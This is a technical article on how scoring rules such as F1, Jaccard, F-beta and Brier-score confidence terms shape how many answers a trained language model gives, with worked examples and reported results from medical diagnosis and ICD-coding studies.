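| {B} | 0.035 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| {C} | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0.035 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected F1** | | **0.68** | **0.73** | **0.69** |

Two codes are best under both F1 and Jaccard. Under Jaccard, the expected rewards for one, two and three codes are 0.59, 0.63 and 0.57. The rule against a second answer therefore holds only when the question has one true answer. Exact match gives {A} and {A, B} the same expected reward, 0.32, because B is as likely to be in the key as not. A coverage reward of one point per correct code gives expected rewards of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7, so the longest list is best.

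When a question requires only one of several acceptable answers, the number of answers that earns the most reward depends on how the scoring program uses the answer key. If the program computes F1 against a list of two acceptable answers, naming one earns 0.67 and naming both earns 1, so the reward encourages an unnecessary second answer. If it instead computes F1 against each acceptable answer separately and keeps the higher score, naming one earns 1 and naming both earns 0.67.

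### Half of the best F1

In both F1 examples, the cut-off is half of the best expected F1. For the patient, half of 0.47 is 0.23, between B at 0.30 and C at 0.20. For the discharge summary, half of 0.73 is 0.37, between B at 0.5 and C at 0.3.

The reason is easiest to see with pooled F1 over a large collection, which is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the answers given and the key entries. One more answer with probability p adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average, and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises if 2p is larger than its current value, F, and so the answer is worth including when

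p > F / 2

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. The proof requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 30% of the answers to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 are correct. Equivalently, the rule includes an answer when the odds that it is correct, p/(1 − p), are at least the Jaccard score of the classifier with the best F1.

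The threshold for including an answer is half the best achievable F1. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and any answer more likely right than wrong belongs in the set. The threshold also depends on the other labels in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a label has a probability of 0.1 and all the other labels in a large batch have a probability of 0.5. The best F1 is near 2/3, so the threshold is near 1/3 and the label is left out. The same label would be included in a batch where no label had a probability above 0.1.

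Lipton and colleagues also show that if a classifier cannot tell cases apart, it maximises F1 by labelling all of them positive. Suppose a code applies to 1% of summaries and a model cannot tell which. Assigning the code to every summary gives an F1 of 0.0198. The threshold is half of that, just under 0.01, so every summary passes with its 1% probability. This affects developers who compute F1 separately for each code and average the results, which is known as macro-F1. The researchers studied how biomedical articles are tagged with 26,853 subject terms, and found that if a model has lost the information that predicts a rare term, maximising macro-F1 leads it to assign that term frequently. Under pooled F1, all terms share one threshold, and terms this rare would normally fall below it.

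Under per-response F1, the threshold varies by question, so a model that has learned the best list lengths for that score may not have learned the best ones for a pooled score. If the best pooled F1 over a collection is 0.70, the threshold is 0.35 for every question. The best response for the patient with four possible diseases is then A alone, whereas under per-response F1 it is A and B.

The half-F1 rule can also fail on a single question if the key may be empty. Suppose a patient takes one drug, there is a 40% chance that she should stop taking it, and the grader gives an empty answer set a score of 1 when the key is also empty. Giving no answers has an expected reward of 0.6, and naming the drug has 0.4. But the rule would include the drug, because its 40% probability is above 0.3, half of the best expected F1.

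### When the probability of each answer is not enough

The calculation for the discharge summary assumed that the codes were independent, but real codes often occur together. Waegeman and colleagues show how much this can matter with two cases, each with four labels whose separate probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first case, exactly one label is correct, and the best answer is the most likely label. In the second, the key is empty half of the time and otherwise contains the most likely label and one of the others. The best response is then to give no answers, which earns 0.5 on average, while giving only the most likely label earns 0.33.

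The set with the highest expected F1 can leave out the most likely answer. In another of their examples, one label is the entire answer key with probability 0.39, and a second label is in the key with probability 0.40 but always alongside several others. Naming only the first label earns an expected F1 of 0.39, while naming only the second earns about 0.11 because it misses the other labels in the key.

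Waegeman and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best set for any pattern of dependence. For each size k, it works out what each answer contributes to the expected F1 of a set with k answers:

contribution = Σₛ P(answer is in the key and the key has s entries) × 2 / (s + k)

For each size k, the algorithm adds up the k highest contributions, then compares the totals across sizes. An answer contributes more if it tends to appear in short keys. For m candidates, this requires about m² probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ᵐ possible keys. The exact method did not clearly beat approximate ones in experiments, which the researchers attribute partly to its having to estimate more quantities.

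A model that picks the most likely complete key, which is the best policy under exact match, can have an expected F1 far below the best possible. The worst-case loss in expected F1 is 0.49 with three candidate labels and 0.87 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. If the model instead includes every label with a probability above 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.5. Typical losses are smaller than these constructed extremes, but the extremes are a reason for caution about training on exact match when the goal is a good F1. Maximising expected Jaccard appears to be even harder, and researchers commonly believe that an exact solution is intractable without independence.

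### Choosing the size with F-beta

On an uncertain single-answer question, a set of k answers that contains the truth has an F-beta of (1 + β²)/(β² + k). Repeating the earlier calculation gives a new condition for adding an answer:

p > S / (k + β²)

At β = 0 this is the Jaccard condition, which no second answer can meet. As β grows, the relative likelihood a second answer needs falls towards zero, and F-beta approaches a coverage reward. The second answer must be more than 80% as likely as the first at β = 0.5, more than half as likely at β = 1 and more than a fifth as likely at β = 2. For a whole collection, the threshold is the best F-beta divided by 1 + β², so at β = 2 it is a fifth of the best score.

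| Question | Answers given | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with one of four diseases | 1 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | 2 | 0.39 | **0.47** | 0.58 |
| | 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.64** |
| | 4 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Summary with three possible codes | 1 | **0.79** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| | 2 | 0.71 | **0.73** | 0.78 |
| | 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | **0.82** |

For the patient, one answer is best when β is below 0.58, two when it is between 0.58 and 1.22, three when it is between 1.22 and 2.45, and four above that. A developer who wants longer lists can therefore raise β and still deduct something for wrong answers. The right value depends on the spread of the model's probabilities, so the same β may produce short lists in one field and long ones in another. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by choosing its cut-off to reach a target coverage rate.

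### Models with inaccurate probabilities

Suppose the true probabilities of the four diseases are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, but an overconfident model estimates them as 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. By the F1 rule it should give only A, since 0.15 is less than 0.35, and its true expected F1 is 0.40. A model that assigns all four equal probability should list them all, which also earns 0.40. Both score 0.07 below the best answer, which is A and B. Under Jaccard, a model only has to identify the most likely disease, and under a coverage reward it only has to list everything possible. F1 is more demanding because the best number of answers depends on the actual probabilities.

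Tran and colleagues give several reasons why accurate probabilities are hard to get, including models that are too simple for the task, scarce or noisy training data, and noisy inputs when the model is in use. Inaccurate probabilities do less harm with a fixed cut-off. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that, for pooled scores, a model only has to rank cases in the right order, because a developer can find the best cut-off on labelled data. The half-F1 rule needs accurate probabilities because it applies directly to them.

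*Check The Scoreboard* found that GPT models rarely abstained and stated high confidence, while Command-R+, a weaker open-weight model, often abstained. All the models were less confident on graduate-level questions than on easier ones, so their stated confidence carries some information. But smaller models and models without explicit reasoning tended to be less consistent, more often ruling out the option they had chosen under ordinary scoring. It is hard to attribute one set of probabilities to a model that contradicts itself like this, and harder still to predict how many answers it would give.

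### How GRPO changes the best number of answers

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it does not simply maximise expected reward, and this can reverse the result for F1. Suppose a group has eight responses about the patient with four possible diseases, and four name only A while four name A and B. If the patient has A, which happens in 40% of cases, the short responses earn 1 and the long ones 0.67. If the patient has B, which happens in 30%, the short responses earn 0 and the long ones 0.67. The long responses have the higher average reward, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so GRPO favours the short responses because they score higher more often.

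After the division, though, every advantage in this group is +1 or −1, so only the order of the two rewards matters. The short responses get the higher reward 40% of the time and the lower reward 30% of the time, so on average the update moves the model towards naming A alone. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would move it towards naming both A and B. Changing β would not help in such a group, because any F-beta with a finite β puts the responses in the same order. A coverage reward would still move the model towards the longer answer, because both kinds of response get the same reward when the patient has A.

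Contests of this kind do not have a consistent winner. Giving A alone beats giving A and B by 40% to 30%, and giving A and B beats giving A, B and C by 70% to 20%. But giving A, B and C beats giving A alone by 50% to 40%.

When a model has very little information about the answer, the division can strongly encourage padding. With 100 equally likely diseases, listing all of them has an expected F1 only 0.01 higher than guessing one. But in a group split evenly between the two answers, the full list beats the single guess 99 times in 100, and the division gives every win the same weight, whatever its margin.

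Groups with more varied responses recover some of the information about the size of the gaps. Suppose three responses name A, three name A and B, and two name only D. The average advantage is then +0.37 for A and B and +0.10 for A alone, so the update favours the pair, as plain expected F1 does. These are calculated results, and how closely real training matches them depends on the mix of responses the model produces. Measured changes in precision and recall are therefore better evidence about a trained model than the calculated best number of answers.

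### Set sizes that the model never tries

If a model gives a second answer in only 1% of its responses, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no second answer for GRPO to reinforce. When a group does contain one, that response gets a higher reward than the others only if its second answer is correct.

Mortier and colleagues consider questions that have one correct answer, where the model is unsure which it is. They prove that for F-beta and several similar rewards, once adding an answer lowers the expected reward, every further answer lowers it again. The expected reward therefore has a single peak, so under plain expected reward a model that occasionally gives one answer more or fewer than usual can reach the best number of answers step by step.

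Exact match doesn't reward gradual progress on a list-all question. If the key has three codes and the model usually gives one, the model earns nothing until it happens to write all three.

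## Fixed-length answer lists with a stated confidence for each answer

A developer can also fix the number of answers in advance. Puri and colleagues at MIT do this in what they call *multi-answer reinforcement learning*. The model must give exactly K distinct answers in one response, and its reward is the number of acceptable answers among them.

This reward measures coverage, so a model that could choose its list length would maximize its reward by listing every answer. With K fixed, an unlikely answer takes a place that a more likely one could have filled. For the patient whose four possible diseases, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, naming A and B with K = 2 earns 0.70 on average, and naming A and D earns 0.50. The best response is always the K most likely answers.

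To stop the model from repeating a correct answer, the training program sets the whole reward to zero if two answers in a list are the same after minor clean-up.

Fixing K removes the incentive to pad, but it also forces the model to give K answers. If the key has N entries, fewer than K, at least K − N answers are wrong, so precision cannot exceed N/K. With K = 3 and a one-entry key, the best possible list has a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. Keys with more than K entries limit recall instead. With K = 3 and a nine-entry key, recall cannot exceed a third, which also limits F1 to 0.50.

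Some familiar training objectives are special cases of this reward:

| Entries in the key (N) | Answers required (K) | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Whether the answer is right, as in ordinary RLVR |
| 1 | More than 1 | Whether any answer is right, called *pass@K* |
| More than 1 | Fewer than N | How many entries the list recovers, at most K |
| More than 1 | N or more | How many entries the list recovers, at most all N |

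Developers usually measure pass@K by sampling K separate responses and checking whether any is right. Suppose ordinary RLVR has taught a model to name disease A for every patient like this one. Three attempts then find the true disease 40% of the time, the same as one attempt. A model that names diseases in proportion to their probabilities finds it within three attempts 64% of the time. One list of A, B and C includes it 90% of the time.

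### Paying for honest confidence

In the second version of the method, the model writes a confidence between 0 and 1 next to each answer. The reward subtracts the mean squared error of these confidences:

R = hits − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is a hit and 0 otherwise. The squared error is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

One patient in the paper is a 61-year-old man with fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). The answer key lists nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The squared errors are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.64, which average 0.42, so the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58.

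The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals p. For an answer that is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.4 and 0.49 for stating 0.9. Many natural-looking penalties lack this property. If the reward subtracted the plain distance between q and the outcome, the average penalty would be 0.48 for an honest 0.4 and only 0.40 for a false 0, so the model would learn to state 0 or 1 instead of its actual confidence.

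Combining a proper scoring rule with a reward for correct answers can still do harm, because the model might choose an answer it knows is wrong in order to be certain about it. For models that give one answer, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that any bounded proper rule avoids this problem if its weight is small enough. With the Brier score, if the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the most likely answer. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. At p = 0.4, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

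Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions with some of the evidence removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% under ordinary RLVR, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the Brier score for single answers, and uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

In practice nobody observes the true probability, only whether an answer was right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes estimating it from the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The method then replaces the confidence in each response with a mixture of that share and the response's own result (0 if wrong, 1 if right). The paper includes a proof that the best confidence for a question, averaged over attempts, is still the true success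 rate.

In a list of K answers, an answer with an honestly stated confidence p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This increases with p, so the K most likely answers remain the best list. If the model could choose K, however, the reward would encourage padding, because the penalty is averaged over the answers. A single answer with p = 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. Adding a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 halves the average penalty and raises the expected reward to 0.28. Padding would therefore be even more attractive than under a reward for hits alone.

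### How DDXPlus gets its lists of diagnoses

The main medical test uses DDXPlus, and its answer keys come from software. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, generated about 1.3 million artificial patients with 49 diseases related to cough, sore throat or breathing problems:

1. A program draws the patient's age, sex and travel history, and then a disease.
2. It draws symptoms and medical history at the rates typical of that disease. The rates come from a knowledge base that a telemedicine company compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers.
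3. The company's rule-based diagnosis system receives all of this information and returns a ranked list of diseases with scores.
4. The researchers remove diseases outside the 49 and rescale the scores into probabilities.
5. They discard the patient if the list does not contain the disease from step 1.

The key is therefore one program's output for a simulated patient generated by another program. Doctors reviewed the knowledge base and vetted the diagnosis system, and *H-DDx* (2025) describes DDXPlus as widely adopted for testing diagnosis models. But the list can rank the patient's actual disease low. For a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, the correct diagnosis comes last of seven at 0.06, below several heart conditions and acid reflux. Under the reward of Puri and colleagues, a list of the three most likely heart conditions would earn the full 3 points without mentioning the collapsed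 lung. Across the dataset, the actual disease comes first for more than 70% of patients.

To balance the dataset, Fansi Tchango and colleagues also raised the rates of rare diseases to at least 10% and capped those of the most common at 100%. A model that learns accurate confidences on DDXPlus learns them for this artificial mix of diseases, so they may be wrong in a clinic.

The researchers' own experiments, with models that predate this use of language models, show how much the choice of answer key matters. They trained one version of a diagnosis system to predict the patient's actual disease and another to predict the whole differential. The first recovered 22% of the differential with 99% precision, and the second recovered 85% with 88% precision. Both included the actual disease about 99% of the time.

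### Results on diagnosis, trivia and code

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly released model with eight billion parameters, to give K = 3 answers on three kinds of question. DDXPlus, which supplied 25,000 patients for training, represents questions with several correct answers. HotPotQA consists of trivia questions that have one correct answer and require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each with many possible solutions.

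They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and did not divide by the group's standard deviation. This avoids the reversals that division can cause when lists compete. Li, Xu and colleagues argue in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* that, on tasks with several correct outputs, this kind of normalisation can amplify a few early high-scoring responses and suppress learning from other valid ones.

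The table compares four ways of getting three answers, all without the confidence term. "Top-1" is the accuracy of a single answer from each set, either the first answer in a list or a random one of three separate responses. The last column gives the average number of tokens for all three answers.

| Task | Method | Average correct | Top-1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Trained on one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
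| | Trained on one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Untrained, prompted for three | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| | Trained on three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA | Trained on one answer, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | Trained on one answer, prompted for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | Untrained, prompted for three | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1,265 |
| | Trained on three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
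| MBPP | Trained on one answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | Trained on one answer, prompted for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Untrained, prompted for three | 0.91 | 0.34 | 665 |
| | Trained on three answers | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

Training on lists gave the most correct answers on every task. On DDXPlus, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format alone accounts for part of the gain and all of the drop. When the prompt asked for three answers, the model trained on single answers scored 0.67, and its top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42.

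The lists were also more varied. Puri and colleagues collected 30 answers per patient from each model, either as 30 separate responses or as ten lists of three. On average, the ten lists contained about eight different answers and the 30 separate responses contained about four. These counts treat different wordings as different answers. For example, the paper's illustration of the answers to one question includes both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition.

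Similarly, two programs on MBPP count as distinct if their syntax differs. In one example, where the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, the first and third programs in the model's list both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, but the third stores the text in variables first. Some of the increase from 0.98 to 1.35 may therefore come from writing the same solution in different ways. The gain in top-1 accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it looks slightly larger than it should because the model trained on single answers did worse (0.29) than the untrained model with a list prompt (0.34).

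### What "average correct" counts

Puri and colleagues define the "average correct" score as hits divided by K, which is precision and cannot exceed 1. The score reaches 1.35 on MBPP, so there it must be the number of correct programs per list of three.

The formula does not fit HotPotQA either. Each question has one correct answer, so hits divided by K could be at most 0.33, and a score of 0.27 would mean that 81% of the lists contained the answer. The researchers say that fewer than 30% did. The 0.27 is therefore pass@3, which equals hits per list when there is one correct answer. But the model trained on single answers scores 0.17, below its top-1 accuracy of 0.19. Three samples should contain the right answer at least as often as one of them chosen at random, so the 0.17 may measure something else, and the true gain may be smaller than it appears in the table.

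The evidence on DDXPlus conflicts about whether 0.79 is a fraction or a count of hits per list. As a fraction, it would mean an average of 2.37 hits per three-answer list. The first answer is right 42% of the time, so the second and third would each have to be right about 97% of the time, although the researchers found that the model puts its most likely answer first. As a count, it would mean a precision of only 0.26.

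An appendix gives different numbers for the same task. The scores for K = 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.78, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62, but the researchers say that the number of correct diagnoses rises with K, so the scores must be fractions of K. They are equivalent to 1.56, 2.04, 2.60 and 3.10 hits per list, whereas the main results give 0.79 hits at K = 3. The numbers differ possibly because the main results count only the patient's actual disease and the appendix counts the whole differential, but Puri and colleagues describe the whole differential as the answer key. The comparison between 0.62 and 0.79 still suggests that training on lists helps, but it does not establish how precise the lists are.

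If the appendix scores are fractions, each additional answer on the list was correct about half the time. Under the half-F1 rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct is always worth including, so even five answers were probably too few to get the best F1 on DDXPlus.

### How accurate the confidences are

*Expected calibration error* measures how far a model's stated confidences are from its accuracy. The researchers sort answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If every answer had a confidence of 0.7 and 55% were right, the error would be 0.15.

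Puri and colleagues also compute a set-level error, which compares the stated chance that a list contains at least one correct answer with how often lists actually contain one. For questions with one correct answer, the stated chance is the sum of the confidences, q₁ + q₂ + q₃. For questions with several, it is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), which assumes that the answers are right or wrong independently.

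| Calibration error | DDXPlus | HotPotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set level, three answers, hits only | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Set level, three answers, with confidence term | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Top answer, three answers, hits only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Top answer, three answers, with confidence term | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Top answer, one answer, with confidence term | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

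The confidence term reduced the error on all three tasks and barely changed the number of hits. On DDXPlus, the set-level error fell from 0.13 to 0.02, while the average-correct score fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

On HotPotQA, the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than the single-answer one. It tended to give confidences that summed to one, as if the right answer had to be on the list. Its pass@3 was 0.27, so calibrated confidences would have summed to about 0.27 on average. The rules allowed this behavior because a response lost its reward only if its confidences summed to more than one. Puri and colleagues say that training could in principle have corrected this, but the model did not explore enough.

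A model can be well calibrated even if its confidences barely separate right answers from wrong ones. On DDXPlus, the model trained with the confidence term got its first answer right 43% of the time. If the same model had stated 0.43 for every patient, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.245. Its actual Brier score for first answers was 0.24, so its confidences carried little information about which patients it had diagnosed correctly.

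### Cutting the list at a chosen confidence

Confidences let a reader shorten a fixed-length list. Suppose a model gives three answers with accurate confidences of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. The full list has an expected 0.90 hits and an expected precision of 0.30. Dropping answers below 0.20 leaves two, with an expected 0.85 hits and an expected precision of 0.43. Another reader could choose a cut-off of 0.50 and keep only the first. Each reader can therefore choose the balance between missed and wrong answers after training, whereas F-beta requires the developer to choose it beforehand.

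The cut-off can only remove answers, so it does not help when the right one is missing from the list. It is also only as reliable as the confidences. If three confidences sum to one, at least one is 0.33 or more, so a cut-off of 0.30 always leaves an answer, even on HotPotQA, where most lists have no correct answer. A cut-off also does not guarantee how often the shortened list contains a correct answer, whereas conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by setting its cut-off on labelled data. The results of Puri and colleagues are for full lists of three, so they do not show how well shortened lists perform.

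When confidences must sum to one, an entry for leftover probability might keep a model that has little idea of the answer from overstating its confidence in any real candidate. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a model for a probability distribution over candidate answers. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above", which holds the probability of everything else. The paper uses this prompt as a baseline for measuring uncertainty and doesn't test whether such an entry would help during training.

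*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) drops the fixed K and asks the model to list all possible answers, with confidences that form a probability distribution. This suits multiple-choice exams such as MedQA, where the known options limit the length of the list. On open-ended questions, the model may be unable to list every possible answer, as the paper acknowledges.

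## Training results with F1 and Jaccard rewards in medicine, science and law

F1 and Jaccard rewards let a model decide how many answers to give, so it can learn how many a question needs. A model that must always give three answers cannot learn this. Several research groups have trained medical models with these rewards. Most begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce recorded answers token by token, and then apply GRPO. The useful comparison is between the model before and after GRPO.

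### Medical coding with an F1 reward

Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to assign ICD codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of records from one Boston hospital. They counted only the 50 most common codes in one version of the task and every code with at least ten training examples in the other.

Without any training on the task, both models did poorly. With the best prompt, Qwen3-4B, the larger model, reached an F1 of 18.2% on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III and named only about 21 valid codes for every 100 in the answer key. Supervised fine-tuning raised its F1 to 72.6%. GRPO then rewarded each sampled code list with its per-response F1, or with 0 if the scoring program could not read the list.

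The table gives pooled scores, in percent, for Qwen3-4B on MIMIC-III. PLM-ICD is an older kind of system, a classifier that scores every code separately and assigns those above a threshold. The "hints" rows use an extra training method described below.

| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers per 100 key entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 commonest codes | Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 107 |
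| | GRPO | 75.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 95 |
| | GRPO with hints | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 101 |
| | PLM-ICD | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 100 |
| All codes | Supervised fine-tuning | 55.0 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 71 |
| | GRPO | 62.8 | 51.4 | 56.5 | 82 |
| | GRPO with hints | 62.9 | 51.4 | 56.6 | 82 |
| | PLM-ICD | 61.0 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 96 |

The last column, which does not appear in the paper, is pooled recall divided by pooled precision. The hits cancel, leaving the number of answers per key entry.

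On the 50 most common codes, GRPO made the lists shorter. For every 100 codes in the answer key, the model gave about 12 fewer answers and 3.5 fewer correct ones, so a net 28% or so of the dropped answers were right. The threshold under the half-F1 rule is about 37% here, so dropping them was correct under the reward. The same calculation gives 26% to 30% for the smaller model and for both models on MIMIC-IV. These are net figures because GRPO may also have swapped some codes for others.

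When all codes were included, the model gave about 10 more answers and got 12 more right for every 100 codes in the answer key, so it must have replaced some wrong codes with right ones. Precision and recall both rose, and F1 went from 45.8% to 56.5%, closing most of the gap to PLM-ICD.

Supervised fine-tuning may have left the lists short because ending a list can be more probable than adding any one code. Suppose that after eight codes the model gives a 30% probability to ending the list and 7% to each of ten further codes. The total probability of another code is 70%, but a program that always takes the most probable continuation will end the list. Rare codes make this worse because they spread the remaining probability over many candidates. GRPO scores whole lists, so it can reinforce the longer ones directly. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and Wang and colleagues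 attribute the gain more generally to training on the quality of the whole code set.

The F1 reward sometimes shortened answer lists. On MIMIC-IV with all codes, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave 103 answers per 100 key entries after supervised fine-tuning and 84 after GRPO. Precision rose from 48.8% to 58.5%, while recall fell from 50.3% to 49.1%. Across the two models and two datasets, lists on the full task ranged from 66 to 103 answers per 100 key entries before GRPO and from 82 to 89 afterwards. The reward seems to have brought the lists to a similar length by lengthening short ones and shortening long ones.

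That length may still be a little short. Wang and colleagues set the threshold of the PLM-ICD classifier to maximize pooled F1 on held-out data, and it then gave 96 answers per 100 key entries on MIMIC-III and 91 on MIMIC-IV. But the best length depends on how well each system's probabilities separate right codes from wrong ones, so these figures are only a rough guide for the language models.

The scoring program removes malformed and invalid codes before it counts, so a code that does not exist lowers neither the reward nor the reported results. This makes precision look better than a hospital would find it. Wang and colleagues cap each response at 196 tokens, which limits padding of any kind.

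### Rare codes and training with hints

The language models trail the classifier by more on macro-F1, which gives a rare code as much weight as a common one, than on pooled F1. On all MIMIC-III codes, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 from 17.4% to 19.4%, while the classifier, PLM-ICD, reached 28.3%. The trained Qwen3-4B is about 9 points behind PLM-ICD on macro-F1 and about 3 points behind on pooled F1.

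The F1 reward gives rare codes the same credit as common ones. If the key has 15 codes and the model lists 12, of which 8 are correct, adding any other correct code raises the F1 from 0.59 to 0.64. But GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes. A classifier scores every code for every patient, whereas a language model must write a code in at least one of its eight responses. Rare codes apply to few summaries, so the model has few chances to write them.

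Wang and colleagues address this with *progressive hint injection*. The procedure runs in rounds:

1. The current model codes the training summaries without help, and a program collects the codes it missed on each one.
2. The program drops the summaries on which the model missed nothing.
3. In the next round of GRPO, each remaining prompt has a 50% chance of including a hint, which names between one and five of the missed codes and states that they apply to the patient.
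4. The reward is still the F1 against the whole key, so copying the hint is not enough.
5. After the round, the program collects the missed codes again.

The program prioritizes hints about rare codes and codes the model often misses. Each code's priority is 1/√(frequency) × 1/recall, with recall counted as at least 0.05. A code that occurs 25 times and has a recall of 10% has 80 times the priority of one that occurs 2,500 times and has a recall of 80%. A cap on high priorities and a cube root reduce that ratio to about four or less, so that the hints are not mostly about a few very rare codes. The model never receives hints during testing.

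The hints solve only part of the problem. All eight responses in a group answer the same prompt and see the same hint. If all eight copy the hinted code, it doesn't affect the differences between their rewards. The model learns about that code specifically only when some responses leave it out, or when it produces the code on a later prompt without a hint.

Hints had a small effect. On all MIMIC-III codes, they raised Qwen3-4B's pooled F1 from 56.5% to 56.6% and its macro-F1 from 19.4% to 20.0%. On MIMIC-IV, pooled F1 rose from 58.6% to 58.7% and macro-F1 from 20.6% to 21.2%. Wang and colleagues report no error ranges, so these small gains may be partly due to chance, although macro-F1 rose for both models on both datasets when all codes were counted.

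On the 50 most common codes, the hints mainly made the lists longer. The model gave about 6 more answers per 100 key entries than with plain GRPO, and about 35% of the extra answers were right. This is close to the half-F1 threshold of 37%, so under that rule F1 should barely change, and it went from 73.6% to 73.5%.

To recover more of the rare codes, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could try F-beta rewards, frequency-balanced rewards, or a bonus for codes the model repeatedly misses. They warn that such rewards must not encourage "broad overprediction and precision collapse". Overprediction could increase quickly. When scores are calculated over a whole collection, an F1 of 56.5% makes a code worth listing if it has a 28% chance of being right, which at the margin means two or three wrong codes for each correct one. At β = 2, the GRPO model's scores correspond to an F-beta of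 0.53, and the threshold falls to about 11%, or eight wrong codes for each correct one. Such a reward would probably raise recall on rare codes, but in a hospital it would also add false entries to patients' records.

### An F1 reward on Chinese hospital records

Wang and colleagues trained a generative language model for ICD coding with reinforcement learning. They believe theirs is the first study to do so, but Zou, Zhang and colleagues (*System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 8*, 2025) had already done something similar for a competition on Chinese hospital records. Each record has one principal diagnosis and several secondary ones. Half of the competition score is exact match on the principal diagnosis and half is F1 on the secondary ones.

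The rewards follow the competition's scoring. On each part of the task, a response earns 0.1 for the correct format and up to 0.9 for its answer. The program scores the principal diagnosis by exact match and the secondary diagnoses by F1. Training used Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and only 800 records. The table shows the competition score on the first test set, which has 200 records.

| Method | Score |
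|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.6 |
| Five supervised models combined | 80.35 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 79.8 |
| GRPO with reasoning and a modified algorithm | 80.78 |
| The same, with extra training data for hard cases | 80.98 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 72 |

Plain GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.2 points, a negligible difference given that one more correct principal diagnosis among 200 records is worth 0.25 points. The later gains came when Zou and colleagues made several changes at once. They discarded training batches in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, weighted all tokens equally, penalised long responses and wrote new versions of the records that the model got wrong.

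The version in the last row of the table also used F1 as the reward for secondary diagnoses, but the model answered without reasoning first, and a different algorithm handled the principal diagnosis. It scored nearly 8 points below the reasoning version, so the training set-up mattered far more here than the choice of reward.

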